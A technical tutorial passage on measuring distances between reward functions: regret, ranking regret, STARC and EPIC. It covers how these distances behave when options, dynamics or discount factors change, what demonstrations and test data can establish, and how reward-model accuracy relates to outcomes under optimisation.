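| Regret | Mismatch | at most regret × (1 − γ)/g | R2: regret 0.01, mismatch 1 |
| Regret | Ranking regret | none | R3: regret 0, W = 0.9999 |
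| Regret | Largest return gap | none | R4: regret 0, gap 9 |

The three bounds on mismatch assume that M weights states by how often the optimised policy visits them. With other weights, the bounds can fail even if all action gaps are wide. This happens in the flat when the robot starts in the kitchen and the learned reward is positive for staying in either room.

The counterexamples with R2 become more extreme as the near tie gets closer. If we replace 0.99 with 1 − ε in both rewards, the regret and the return gap are ε and the ranking regret is about 2ε, but the mismatch remains 1. This is why the bounds on mismatch have g in the denominator.

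The largest return gap is the only distance in the table that changes when we rescale the learned reward, so none of the others bounds it. Dividing both rewards by their ranges fixes this, because the range of their difference is then at most 2W.

No similar fix lets us deduce a small ranking regret from a small mismatch or regret, even when action gaps are wide, because neither contains any information about policies below the best. Suppose the true reward for actions a, b and c is (1, 0.5, 0) and the learned one is (1, 0, 0.5). The best action beats the others by at least 0.5 under both rewards, and mismatch and regret are 0. But the ranking regret is 0.75, because an agent can move from an even mixture of a and b to c without lowering its return under the learned reward, while its true return falls from 0.75 to 0.

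Regret and ranking regret link the other distances to those in the table. STARC distances and ranking regret bound each other, while a small EPIC distance guarantees a small regret only relative to the length of R1. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that a small KL distance also guarantees a small regret in one-step choices. The converse does not hold.

### When an option disappears

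All these guarantees are for one environment. In the case from Gleave and colleagues in which the user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward prefers A to C to B, nothing goes wrong until A becomes unreachable. R1 and R3 are a numerical version of it, with actions a, b and c leading to the three states. Suppose a is no longer available:

| Learned reward | Greedy-action mismatch | Regret of the optimised policy | Largest return gap | Worst-case ranking regret |
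|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| R3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| R4 | 0 | 0 | 8.91 | 0 |

The ranking of R2 and R3 has reversed under both mismatch and regret. R2's only error was in how it ordered a and b, which no longer matters. Optimizing R3 now leads to c, so the agent loses all the reward it could have earned.

The return gap and the ranking regret of R3 were already large while a was available. Both are maxima over all policies, and closing off an option only removes policies, so neither the largest return gap nor the largest loss from a move that the learned reward permits can grow. The regret of the optimised policy can grow, because removing that policy forces the agent to use another, whose loss wasn't previously counted.

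This protection applies to the absolute loss, not to the loss as a share of the range. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0.01, 0) and the learned one is (1, 0, 0.01). While a is available, the ranking regret is 0.02. Without a, the two rewards rank the remaining actions in opposite orders, so the ranking regret is 1, even though the agent loses only 0.01. An engineer who cares about the share needs to recompute it when actions are removed.

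### When the transitions or the discount change

Making the results of actions less certain can also change whether two rewards have the same optimal policy, even if the available actions stay the same. Gleave and colleagues construct two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid, called Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so a test that trains a policy on each could wrongly treat them as equivalent. If the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff follows the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 there to avoid the risk of falling into the cliff, which carries a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

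A measure that covers all policies can also give a bound that still holds after this change. Suppose the reward depends only on the cells the agent leaves and enters, and the agent can slip only into cells it could have chosen to enter. A randomised policy in the deterministic grid can then reproduce any behaviour in the slippery one. If the start and the discount factor are the same, the largest return gap and the largest ranking loss in the deterministic grid are therefore upper bounds on those in the slippery grid.

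The argument fails when the new environment allows steps that were impossible before, or when the reward depends on the action. In the slippery hall, the robot can try to move but stay where it is. If every move succeeded in the old environment, the learned reward for a failed move had no effect on any return there, so none of the four measures could have detected an error in it.

A new discount factor can do as much damage, even if the transitions stay the same. In the flat, the shaped reward with a hall potential of 10 ranks all policies correctly at γ = 0.9. Now suppose the robot plans with γ = 0.8:

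- Waiting in the hall forever, at −1 per step, returns −1/0.2 = −5.
- Going to the kitchen, for −10, and staying there, at 1 per step, returns −10 + 0.8 × 5 = −6.

The robot therefore stays in the hall. This returns 0 under the true reward, while the kitchen policy returns 4, so the robot gets none of the available return. The shaping adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but at the new discount factor of 0.8, only 0.8Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would cancel. The difference is 0.1Φ(s′), a bonus of 1 for every step that ends in the hall. With a potential of 100 in the hall, the bonus is the same even if γ changes only from 0.9 to 0.89, which is why Skalse and Abate's theorem on discount factors covers even tiny changes.

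### What to recompute

Mismatch, regret, the largest return gap, ranking regret and every STARC distance depend on the transition function and the discount factor, so the engineer must recompute them after a change in either. If the change only removes options or adds the harmless kind of slipping, the old return gap is still a valid upper limit on the new one.

Skalse and colleagues remark that the value function in value-adjusted levelling could come from a different environment. An engineer could then reuse old value estimates, but this isn't safe in general, so the values should come from the new environment too. Suppose two learned rewards differ only on a step that was possible in the old environment and is impossible in the new one. They rank all policies identically in the new environment, but their old value estimates differ, so they get different standard forms and a positive distance.

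EPIC is designed to hold across transition functions, and its value stays the same when they change if the engineer keeps the same distributions of states, actions and steps. Its regret bound also holds when they change, but it is weak even in the flat, where uniform coverage gives a coverage constant of 8. There, the bound guarantees that the robot loses less than 1 only if the EPIC distance from the true reward is below 0.0008. EPIC uses the discount factor γ to remove shaping, so it too needs recomputing when γ changes. Computed with γ = 0.9, it gives a distance of 0 between the two rewards that led to total failure at γ = 0.8.

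Despite its faults, plain subtraction also gives a guarantee for every transition function. If two rewards differ by at most δ in every entry, the regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) from any starting state. In the flat, δ below 0.05 guarantees a loss of less than 1. The engineer can first rescale and shape the learned reward to fit the true one as closely as possible, so that harmless differences don't count. Neither change affects the optimal policies in any environment with the same discount factor. But δ covers all steps, including impossible ones, where a learned reward is rarely accurate.

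### Why no distance can bound regret from below everywhere

These guarantees across environments are all upper limits. Gleave and colleagues point out that no useful distance can give a lower limit on regret in arbitrary environments. Suppose the regret were at least L × d(R1, R2) in every environment, for some distance d and positive constant L. In their environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, the regret is 0 for any two rewards that depend only on the state, so d must be 0 for every such pair, even a reward and its negative.

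(The restriction to rewards that depend only on the state is necessary. If the reward depends on the action, the agent can still choose well or badly when its actions have no effect on the next state.)

STARC distances avoid this problem because they depend on the environment. In the random environment, both rewards give all policies the same return, so their STARC distance is 0. An engineer who wants a large distance to mean that something can go wrong therefore has to specify the environment where it might happen.

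### Choosing a distance for a purpose

If the engineer knows the environment and expects training to find the optimum, the regret of the optimised policy is the natural choice of distance. By that measure R3 is better than R2, because optimising R3 loses no return. If the engineer compares two rewards through a proxy reward, the range of the difference is safer than regret because it satisfies the triangle inequality.

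If training may stop early, R2 is better than R3. A policy within 0.01 of the best return under R2 loses at most about 0.02 under R1, but a policy equally close to the best under R3 can have the largest possible loss under R1. Ranking regret and STARC distances both show this difference, while regret and mismatch don't.

When a learned reward will be transferred to a known environment, the engineer should recompute regret or ranking regret in that environment. If there are several candidate environments, the largest value across them is a reasonable summary. If the new environment is unknown, the engineer can still use EPIC with broad coverage to compare learned rewards with one another, but its bound on regret will rarely be tight enough to certify one of them as safe.

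The choice is less clear when the purpose is to explain someone's behaviour. Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitating a person, which doesn't require inferring their true preferences, and understanding what the person wants, which does. Greedy-action mismatch or the KL distance is suitable for imitation, with each state weighted by how often the person visits it. R3 correctly predicts that a person with the preferences R1 will choose a, and R2 doesn't. But R3 wrongly implies that the person would choose c if a were unavailable. An observer who wants to know what the person values needs a distance that compares whole rankings, even if the person has only ever chosen a.

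## What demonstrations and test data can establish

In practice, nobody can write down the true reward, so engineers learn one from someone's behaviour or a set of labelled examples. How close this evidence can bring them to the true reward depends on which distance we use. Suppose an observer sees an expert choose a over b and c every time. The reward (1, 0, 0) then has zero regret, whatever the expert's own reward is. But the observer can't tell whether the expert's reward is R1 = (1, 0.99, 0) or R3 = (1, 0, 0.99), which rank the other policies very differently.

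### All the rewards that explain an expert

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert's policy has the highest return. Lazzati and colleagues use this definition, while earlier work also required the expert to act optimally in states the expert never visits. In the one-step example with rewards between 0 and 1, the set consists of all rewards that give neither b nor c more than a. R1, R3 and every constant reward belong to it.

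Demonstrations don't single out one feasible reward, so theorists often ask an algorithm to estimate the whole set. They can measure the estimate's error by its Hausdorff distance from the true set, this time computed from distances between rewards. Suppose an algorithm wrongly concludes that the expert chooses b, and we measure the distance between two rewards by their largest return gap. The feasible reward (1, 0, 0) is then 0.5 away from the closest reward in the estimate, (0.5, 0.5, 0). No reward in either set is farther from the other set, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.5.

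When there are few states, algorithms can estimate the feasible set from a reasonable number of samples. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this becomes impractical when there are many states, even if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their proof uses a one-step task with S equally likely starting states and two actions. The first action has the same unknown reward θ, between −1 and 1, in every state, and the second has a reward of 0.

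1. If the expert takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1.
2. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, both actions must be optimal, so θ has to be 0.
3. The largest return gap between θ = 1 and θ = 0 is 1, so the two feasible sets have a Hausdorff distance of 1.
4. An algorithm that hasn't seen the expert act in the exceptional state can't tell the two cases apart.

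The algorithm must therefore observe the expert in all S states, even though it needs to learn only one number. With a million states, a single unobserved choice can change the estimate from one extreme to the other. The same proof works for any metric between sets of rewards, because the two feasible sets differ and so are a fixed positive distance apart.

### Why one learned reward can't have a small return gap

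An engineer needs a single reward to train an agent, rather than a set of candidates. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find a reward with a small largest return gap from the true one, even if it knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly. Suppose a policy visits only states that the expert never visits. In a task with H steps and rewards of at most 1, the demonstrations are consistent with that policy having a return of either 0 or H. By the triangle inequality, the return that any chosen reward gives this policy differs from at least one of those values by H/2 or more.

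In the one-step example, the largest return gap between R1 and R3 is 0.99, so every learned reward is at least 0.495 from one of them, however often the expert chooses a. The same argument applies to any pseudometric that puts two feasible rewards far apart. Under the L2 version of STARC, R1 and R3 are 1.72 apart, out of a maximum of 2, so every learned reward is at least 0.86 from one of them.

Yet several earlier papers, including the one by Zhao, Wang and Bai, seem to guarantee a small return gap from demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues resolve the contradiction by looking at what those guarantees take as given. In the discounted setting, we can write any feasible reward, averaged over next states, as

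R(s, a) = V(s) − A(s, a) − γE[V(s′)],

where V is the optimal value of each state and A is the shortfall of each action, which is zero for the expert's actions and never negative. (This is the equation for Q* solved backwards, as in Xu's proof.) The demonstrations and the environment data show which actions have a shortfall of zero and where each action leads. They don't reveal V or the other shortfalls.

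For every choice of V and A, the earlier algorithms are guaranteed to produce a reward close to the one that V and A define. In the one-step example, supplying a value of 1 and shortfalls of (0, 0.01, 1) gives R1, while shortfalls of (0, 1, 0.01) give R3. A user can therefore find the true reward this way only if they already know the true V and A. Similarly, a small Hausdorff distance guarantees that the estimated set contains a reward close to the true one, but it doesn't indicate which reward that is.

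### Reward compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues propose a less demanding goal than estimating the whole feasible set. Their algorithm takes one candidate reward and estimates its (non)compatibility, which is how much less return the expert's policy earns than an optimal policy under that reward. It accepts the candidate if this loss is at most a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero and perfect estimates, it would accept exactly the rewards in the feasible set.

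This removes the problem with the exceptional state. If the expert takes the second action in one state out of a million, θ = 1 is no longer feasible, but its (non)compatibility is only 0.000001. An algorithm that misses the exceptional state makes an equally small error. When rewards and transitions are both linear in d known features, the number of demonstrations needed grows with d and the length of the task, not with the number of states.

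The engineer can also choose which errors to avoid by adjusting the threshold. Suppose all estimates are correct to within ε and the engineer wants to accept candidates with a true (non)compatibility of at most Δ. If the engineer accepts only estimates up to Δ − ε, every accepted candidate meets this standard. Raising the threshold to Δ + ε instead ensures that no candidate meeting the standard is rejected.

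The method needs data about actions the expert doesn't take, since the best return under a candidate reward depends on where those actions lead. Suppose an expert always takes the first of two actions, which leads to a state where the candidate reward is 0. The candidate reward is 1 in a second state, but the recorded data don't show whether the other action leads there. The (non)compatibility is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and more recordings of the same behaviour won't show which is correct. For fixed data sets, Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the best and worst values over all environments that fit the data. A cautious engineer can use the worst value.

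As we saw with constant rewards, a (non)compatibility of zero doesn't make a reward safe to optimise. Lazzati and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that every nearly optimal policy under the learned reward takes each step about as often as the expert does. Such a policy's true return must be close to the expert's, because return depends only on how often a policy takes each step. An engineer can check this condition without knowing the true reward, but only by showing that optimising the learned reward leads to imitating the expert. A reward that led to a better policy than the expert's through different steps would fail this condition.

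Demonstrations in several environments give more information. If the expert also chooses between b and c when a is unavailable, the observer can tell R1 from R3. Lazzati and colleagues suggest looking for a reward whose largest (non)compatibility across the environments is small.

### Watching someone who is still learning

People often demonstrate a task before they have mastered it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards, and who must name a reward function before each step. The observer succeeds if the total error over T steps grows more slowly than T, so that the average error goes to zero.

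The paper first assumes only that the learner's average loss compared with always taking the best action goes to zero. With one state and rewards between 0 and 1, a very simple strategy succeeds if we measure error by the regret of the optimised policy (the paper's best-response distance). Before each step, the observer names a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for every other action. An agent that optimises this reward copies the learner one step late. If the learner loses at most f(T) in total, the agent loses at most 1 + f(T), where the 1 accounts for the loss on the first guess.

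The paper extends this to several states, with a bound of |S| + f(T), and says that the same proof applies. As the paper defines the error, the bound can't hold in every environment. Suppose the first action leads irreversibly to a good room or a bad one, and the learner picks the good room. The observer has to name a reward before seeing any action, and an agent that optimises it may enter the bad room. The paper measures error by replaying the whole episode with the observer's policies, so the agent loses reward at every later step because of this one mistake. The extension needs another assumption, for example that an agent can recover from early mistakes.

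For distances that cover more than the best action, the paper proves that no strategy works:

1. Suppose the learner always takes a. This is optimal if the true reward is (1, 0, 0), and also if it is the constant reward (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
2. The observer sees the same actions in both cases and so names the same rewards.
3. The L2 distance between the two true rewards is 0.82. By the triangle inequality, the observer's average error is at least 0.41 in one of the two cases, however long the learner continues.

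The same argument applies to the Boltzmann policies of the two rewards. With β = 10, one policy almost always takes action a and the other takes it a third of the time. The average KL distance is at least 0.22 in one of the two cases, whatever the observer names.

### What mistakes reveal

The result changes if the learner sometimes takes worse actions in a predictable way. The paper's second learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is its estimate of the reward, which gradually approaches the true reward. It takes bad actions less often than mediocre ones, so its action frequencies contain information about every action.

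The observer inverts the formula. If p(a) is the share of past steps in which the learner took action a, the estimated reward is

R(a) = (1/β)(log p(a) − average of log p over all actions) + constant.

The constant is necessary because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the learner's behaviour. The paper assumes that the observer knows the sum of the true rewards, which fixes the constant.

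Suppose the learner already knows that its reward is R1, and β is 2. In 1,000 choices, it picks action a about 473 times, b about 463 times and c about 64 times. The formula correctly gives a reward difference of log(473/64)/2 = 1.00 between a and c, and log(463/64)/2 = 0.99 between b and c. In a real sample, the counts vary by chance, and the typical error in the difference between a and b is about 0.03, three times the true difference of 0.01. After 1,000 choices, the observer knows that c is much worse than the other two but can't tell which of those two is better. By contrast, an observer watching an expert learns only which action is best.

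The paper proves that if the learner's total error grows roughly as √T, so does the total error in the estimated rewards, measured by the largest error for any action. A similar result holds for Q* with several states if rarely visited states are given less weight. The bounds start only after the learner has tried every action, and they contain the factor 1/κ, where κ is the probability of the rarest action. A learner that makes fewer mistakes therefore reveals its preferences more slowly. With β = 2, κ is about 0.064 for R1, but with β = 10, the learner takes c only once in about 42,000 choices.

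The paper leaves open whether an observer of this second learner can also achieve a small KL distance or a small regret. For one-step choices, it conjectures that the total KL distance can grow as slowly as β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. This rate doesn't depend on the rarest action. The bound on reward errors already gives a weaker result, with a slower rate. If no reward is wrong by more than e, the regret is at most 2e and the KL distance is at most 2βe, so both averages also go to zero once the learner has tried every action.

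For one-step choices, the results are:

| How the observer's error is measured | Learner whose average loss goes to zero | Learner that approaches a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the optimised policy | average error can go to zero | average error can go to zero, best rate unknown |
| KL distance between Boltzmann policies | impossible | average error can go to zero, best rate unknown |
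| Largest error in any reward | impossible | average error can go to zero |

### A slightly wrong model of the demonstrator

The positive results in the last column depend on knowing how the learner's choices relate to its reward, which nobody knows exactly for people. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines how far the learned reward can be from the true one if the assumed model of behaviour is slightly wrong. It measures this with the halved STARC distance, whose maximum is 1.

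The paper represents a behavioural model as a function f from rewards to policies. The demonstrator actually follows another function, g. The algorithm observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and finds a reward R such that f(R) is the same policy. The paper calls f ε-robust to g if R is always within ε of R*, R would also be within ε of R* if the model were correct, and f can produce every policy that g can.

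The assumption that the demonstrator is optimal fails the second condition for small ε. An expert who always chooses action a is optimal under both R1 and R3, and half the distance between these rewards is 0.86. An algorithm can therefore infer a reward far from the true one even when its model of the demonstrator is exactly right.

The Boltzmann model does better because, in a known environment, it determines the reward up to shaping and next-state redistribution, which don't affect a STARC distance. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is ε-robust to another model exactly when the demonstrator described by that other model acts like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward is within ε of the true one. For example, if a person with the reward R1 consistently undervalues b by 0.05 when choosing, the algorithm learns (1, 0.94, 0), which is only about 0.02 from R1.

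A wrong value of β is harmless when rewards are compared by STARC distances, which ignore scale. If the person chooses with β = 2 and the algorithm assumes β = 1, every learned reward difference is twice as large as it should be.

### Small changes in behaviour

The misspecification paper proves that under any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, the learned reward can be far from the true one even when the demonstrator's policy is close to what the model predicts. For any tolerance in the policy, however small, and any ε below 1, some pair of rewards is more than ε apart but produces policies within that tolerance of each other.

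For example, the rewards 0.001 × R1 and −0.001 × R1 rank policies in opposite orders, so their distance is 1. But with β = 2, a person with either reward chooses almost evenly among the three actions, and no action's probability differs by more than 0.001 between the two rewards. An observer would need on the order of a million choices to tell the rewards apart.

Skalse and Abate point out that the proof relies on rewards close to a trivial one, which gives every policy the same return, and that people are unlikely to have such rewards. They suggest requiring a minimum length for every reward the algorithm considers. This minimum has to apply after canonicalisation, because adding 1 to all entries of the two tiny rewards gives each a length of about 1.7 without changing behaviour. The theorem in the earlier paper also still holds if all rewards have the same length.

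For a person with clear preferences, a small change in behaviour usually does much less damage. Suppose someone with reward R1 and β = 2 chooses c with probability 0.074 instead of 0.064. The estimated reward difference between c and the other two actions changes by about 0.08, and the ranking of policies stays almost the same.

### Errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

The paper's results on discounting and dynamics don't depend on near-trivial rewards. If the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. This holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping doesn't affect, including the optimality and Boltzmann models, as long as actions have some influence on the next state.

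In the flat, suppose two people plan with γ = 0.9, while the algorithm assumes 0.89. The first person gets 1 for each step of staying in the kitchen. The second person's reward is the same except for shaping with a hall potential of 1,000:

| Step | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | −100 |
| Move to the kitchen | 0 | −1,000 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Move to the hall | 0 | 900 |

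Both people behave identically, so the algorithm learns the same reward for both. But at γ = 0.89, staying in the hall is better under the second person's reward. Waiting there forever returns about −909, while going to the kitchen and staying there returns about −992. The kitchen is still better under the first person's reward, so the learned reward can't be close to both people's rewards. With larger potentials, the distance between two such rewards can approach 1, and the learned reward must be at least half that distance from one of them.

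An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.89 cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping with 0.89, and these rewards can rank policies very differently at γ = 0.9. Comparing the rewards at 0.9, where the two people's rewards are equivalent, therefore doesn't help.

Next-state redistribution causes the same problem when the algorithm assumes slightly wrong transition probabilities. Suppose moves out of the slippery hall succeed with probability 0.8, but the algorithm assumes 0.79. One person's reward is 1 for arriving in the kitchen and 0 for slipping, and another's is 1,001 for arriving and −4,000 for slipping. Both rewards average 0.8 in the real hall, so both people behave the same way. At the assumed probability of 0.79, the first reward averages 0.79 and the second about −49, so leaving the hall would be pointless under the second reward.

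These theorems rule out a guarantee for all possible rewards, but they don't establish how large the error usually is. The second person in each example has a very strange reward, and the smaller the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the stranger the reward has to be. The misspecification paper suggests restricting the set of rewards to avoid such pairs, but warns that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Skalse and Abate also cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the learned reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

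These errors matter less for imitation than for finding out what the demonstrator wants. By construction, the learned reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy under the algorithm's assumptions. If an engineer only wants to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment and computes the policy under those same assumptions, they may not notice that the discount factor is wrong.

### When a low test error guarantees a low regret

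With labelled data, the engineer doesn't have to infer a reward from behaviour. Suppose the engineer has a test set of steps with their true rewards, and the test error e is the average absolute difference between the true and the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow a large regret. This seems to conflict with another result they prove, that for a fixed test distribution that includes every step, a low enough test error guarantees a low regret.

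The guarantee follows from the bounds in the section on return gaps. If every step has a probability of at least p in the test distribution, no single reward can be wrong by more than e/p, because that error alone would raise the average above e. The regret is therefore at most

2e / (p(1 − γ)).

In the flat, with the four possible steps equally likely and γ = 0.9, the upper bound on regret is 80e, where e is the test error, so a test error below 0.0125 guarantees a regret below 1.

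The regret can still be large because p can be tiny. Suppose the engineer tests the reward that gives 1 for staying in either room, which is wrong only about waiting in the hall. The kitchen policy never waits in the hall, so the test error is 0 if all the test steps come from it. If waiting in the hall makes up 0.1% of the test steps, the test error is 0.001. In both cases, an agent that optimises the learned reward never leaves the hall and loses the whole return of 9. With 0.1% coverage, guaranteeing a regret below 1 would require a test error below 0.00005.

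A sharper version of the bound shows where the danger lies. Let C1 be the largest ratio between how often the truly optimal policy makes a step (as a share of its discounted steps) and how often the test set contains it. Let C2 be the same ratio for the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Then

regret ≤ (C1 + C2) e / (1 − γ).

In the example with 0.1% coverage, C1 is about 1, because nearly all the test data come from the kitchen policy. C2 is 1,000, because the optimised policy takes only the step that is rare in the test set. The bound is 10.01, and the true regret is 9.

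Good demonstrations can keep C1 low, but C2 depends on a policy that doesn't exist until someone optimises the learned reward. After training, the engineer can draw new steps from the trained policy, obtain their true rewards and measure the error again. If the error is low on these steps and on those of a good reference policy, and the trained policy's return under the learned reward is at least as high as the reference's, the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference. If the engineer then changes the reward and trains again, they need to repeat the test on the new policy.

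### Rare replies and penalties for change

Broad coverage is unrealistic when there are very many possible actions, as in writing text. Suppose a language model can give a million different bad replies to a question. Under any test distribution, at least one of these replies has a probability of at most one in a million. If the learned reward overrates this reply by 2 and is correct everywhere else, the test error is at most 0.000002, but the best policy under the learned reward may give this reply every time.

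Training methods for language models often penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties. A common penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/λ).

For example, suppose the reference policy almost always gives replies whose true and learned rewards are both 0.5. Once in a million replies, it gives one with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 2. With λ = 0.2, the optimised policy gives the bad reply about 0.2% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it does so about 77% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. The average test error on the reference policy's replies is 0.000002 in both cases. The penalty works well if it is strong enough for the largest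 error, whose size can't be inferred from the average error.

### What pairwise accuracy can predict

Engineers often test reward models for language models on pairs of replies, one of which people prefer. The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher reward. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, this accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards.

How well accuracy predicts the resulting policy depends on how strongly that policy is optimised. Consider 1,000 possible replies with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. Reward model X ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst reply first. It gets 99.8% of all pairs right. Reward model Y puts the ten best replies first in the right order and ranks the other 990 at random, so its accuracy is about 51%. Suppose a simple policy draws n replies at random and keeps the one with the highest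 learned reward. Its average true reward is:

| Number of replies drawn | Reward model X, 99.8% accurate | Reward model Y, 51% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

With four draws, the more accurate model is much better, because the worst reply rarely comes up. With a thousand, it comes up in about 63% of cases, and X selects it each time. An experiment that finds a close link between accuracy and results under weak optimisation therefore doesn't show that the link will hold under strong optimisation.

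Accuracy also doesn't measure differences in scale, which matter when training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a good and a bad reply equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.01 and 0. Both have perfect accuracy. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good reply more than 99.99% of the time under the first model but only 52.5% of the time under the second. Dividing the second model's rewards by their range before training would remove the difference.
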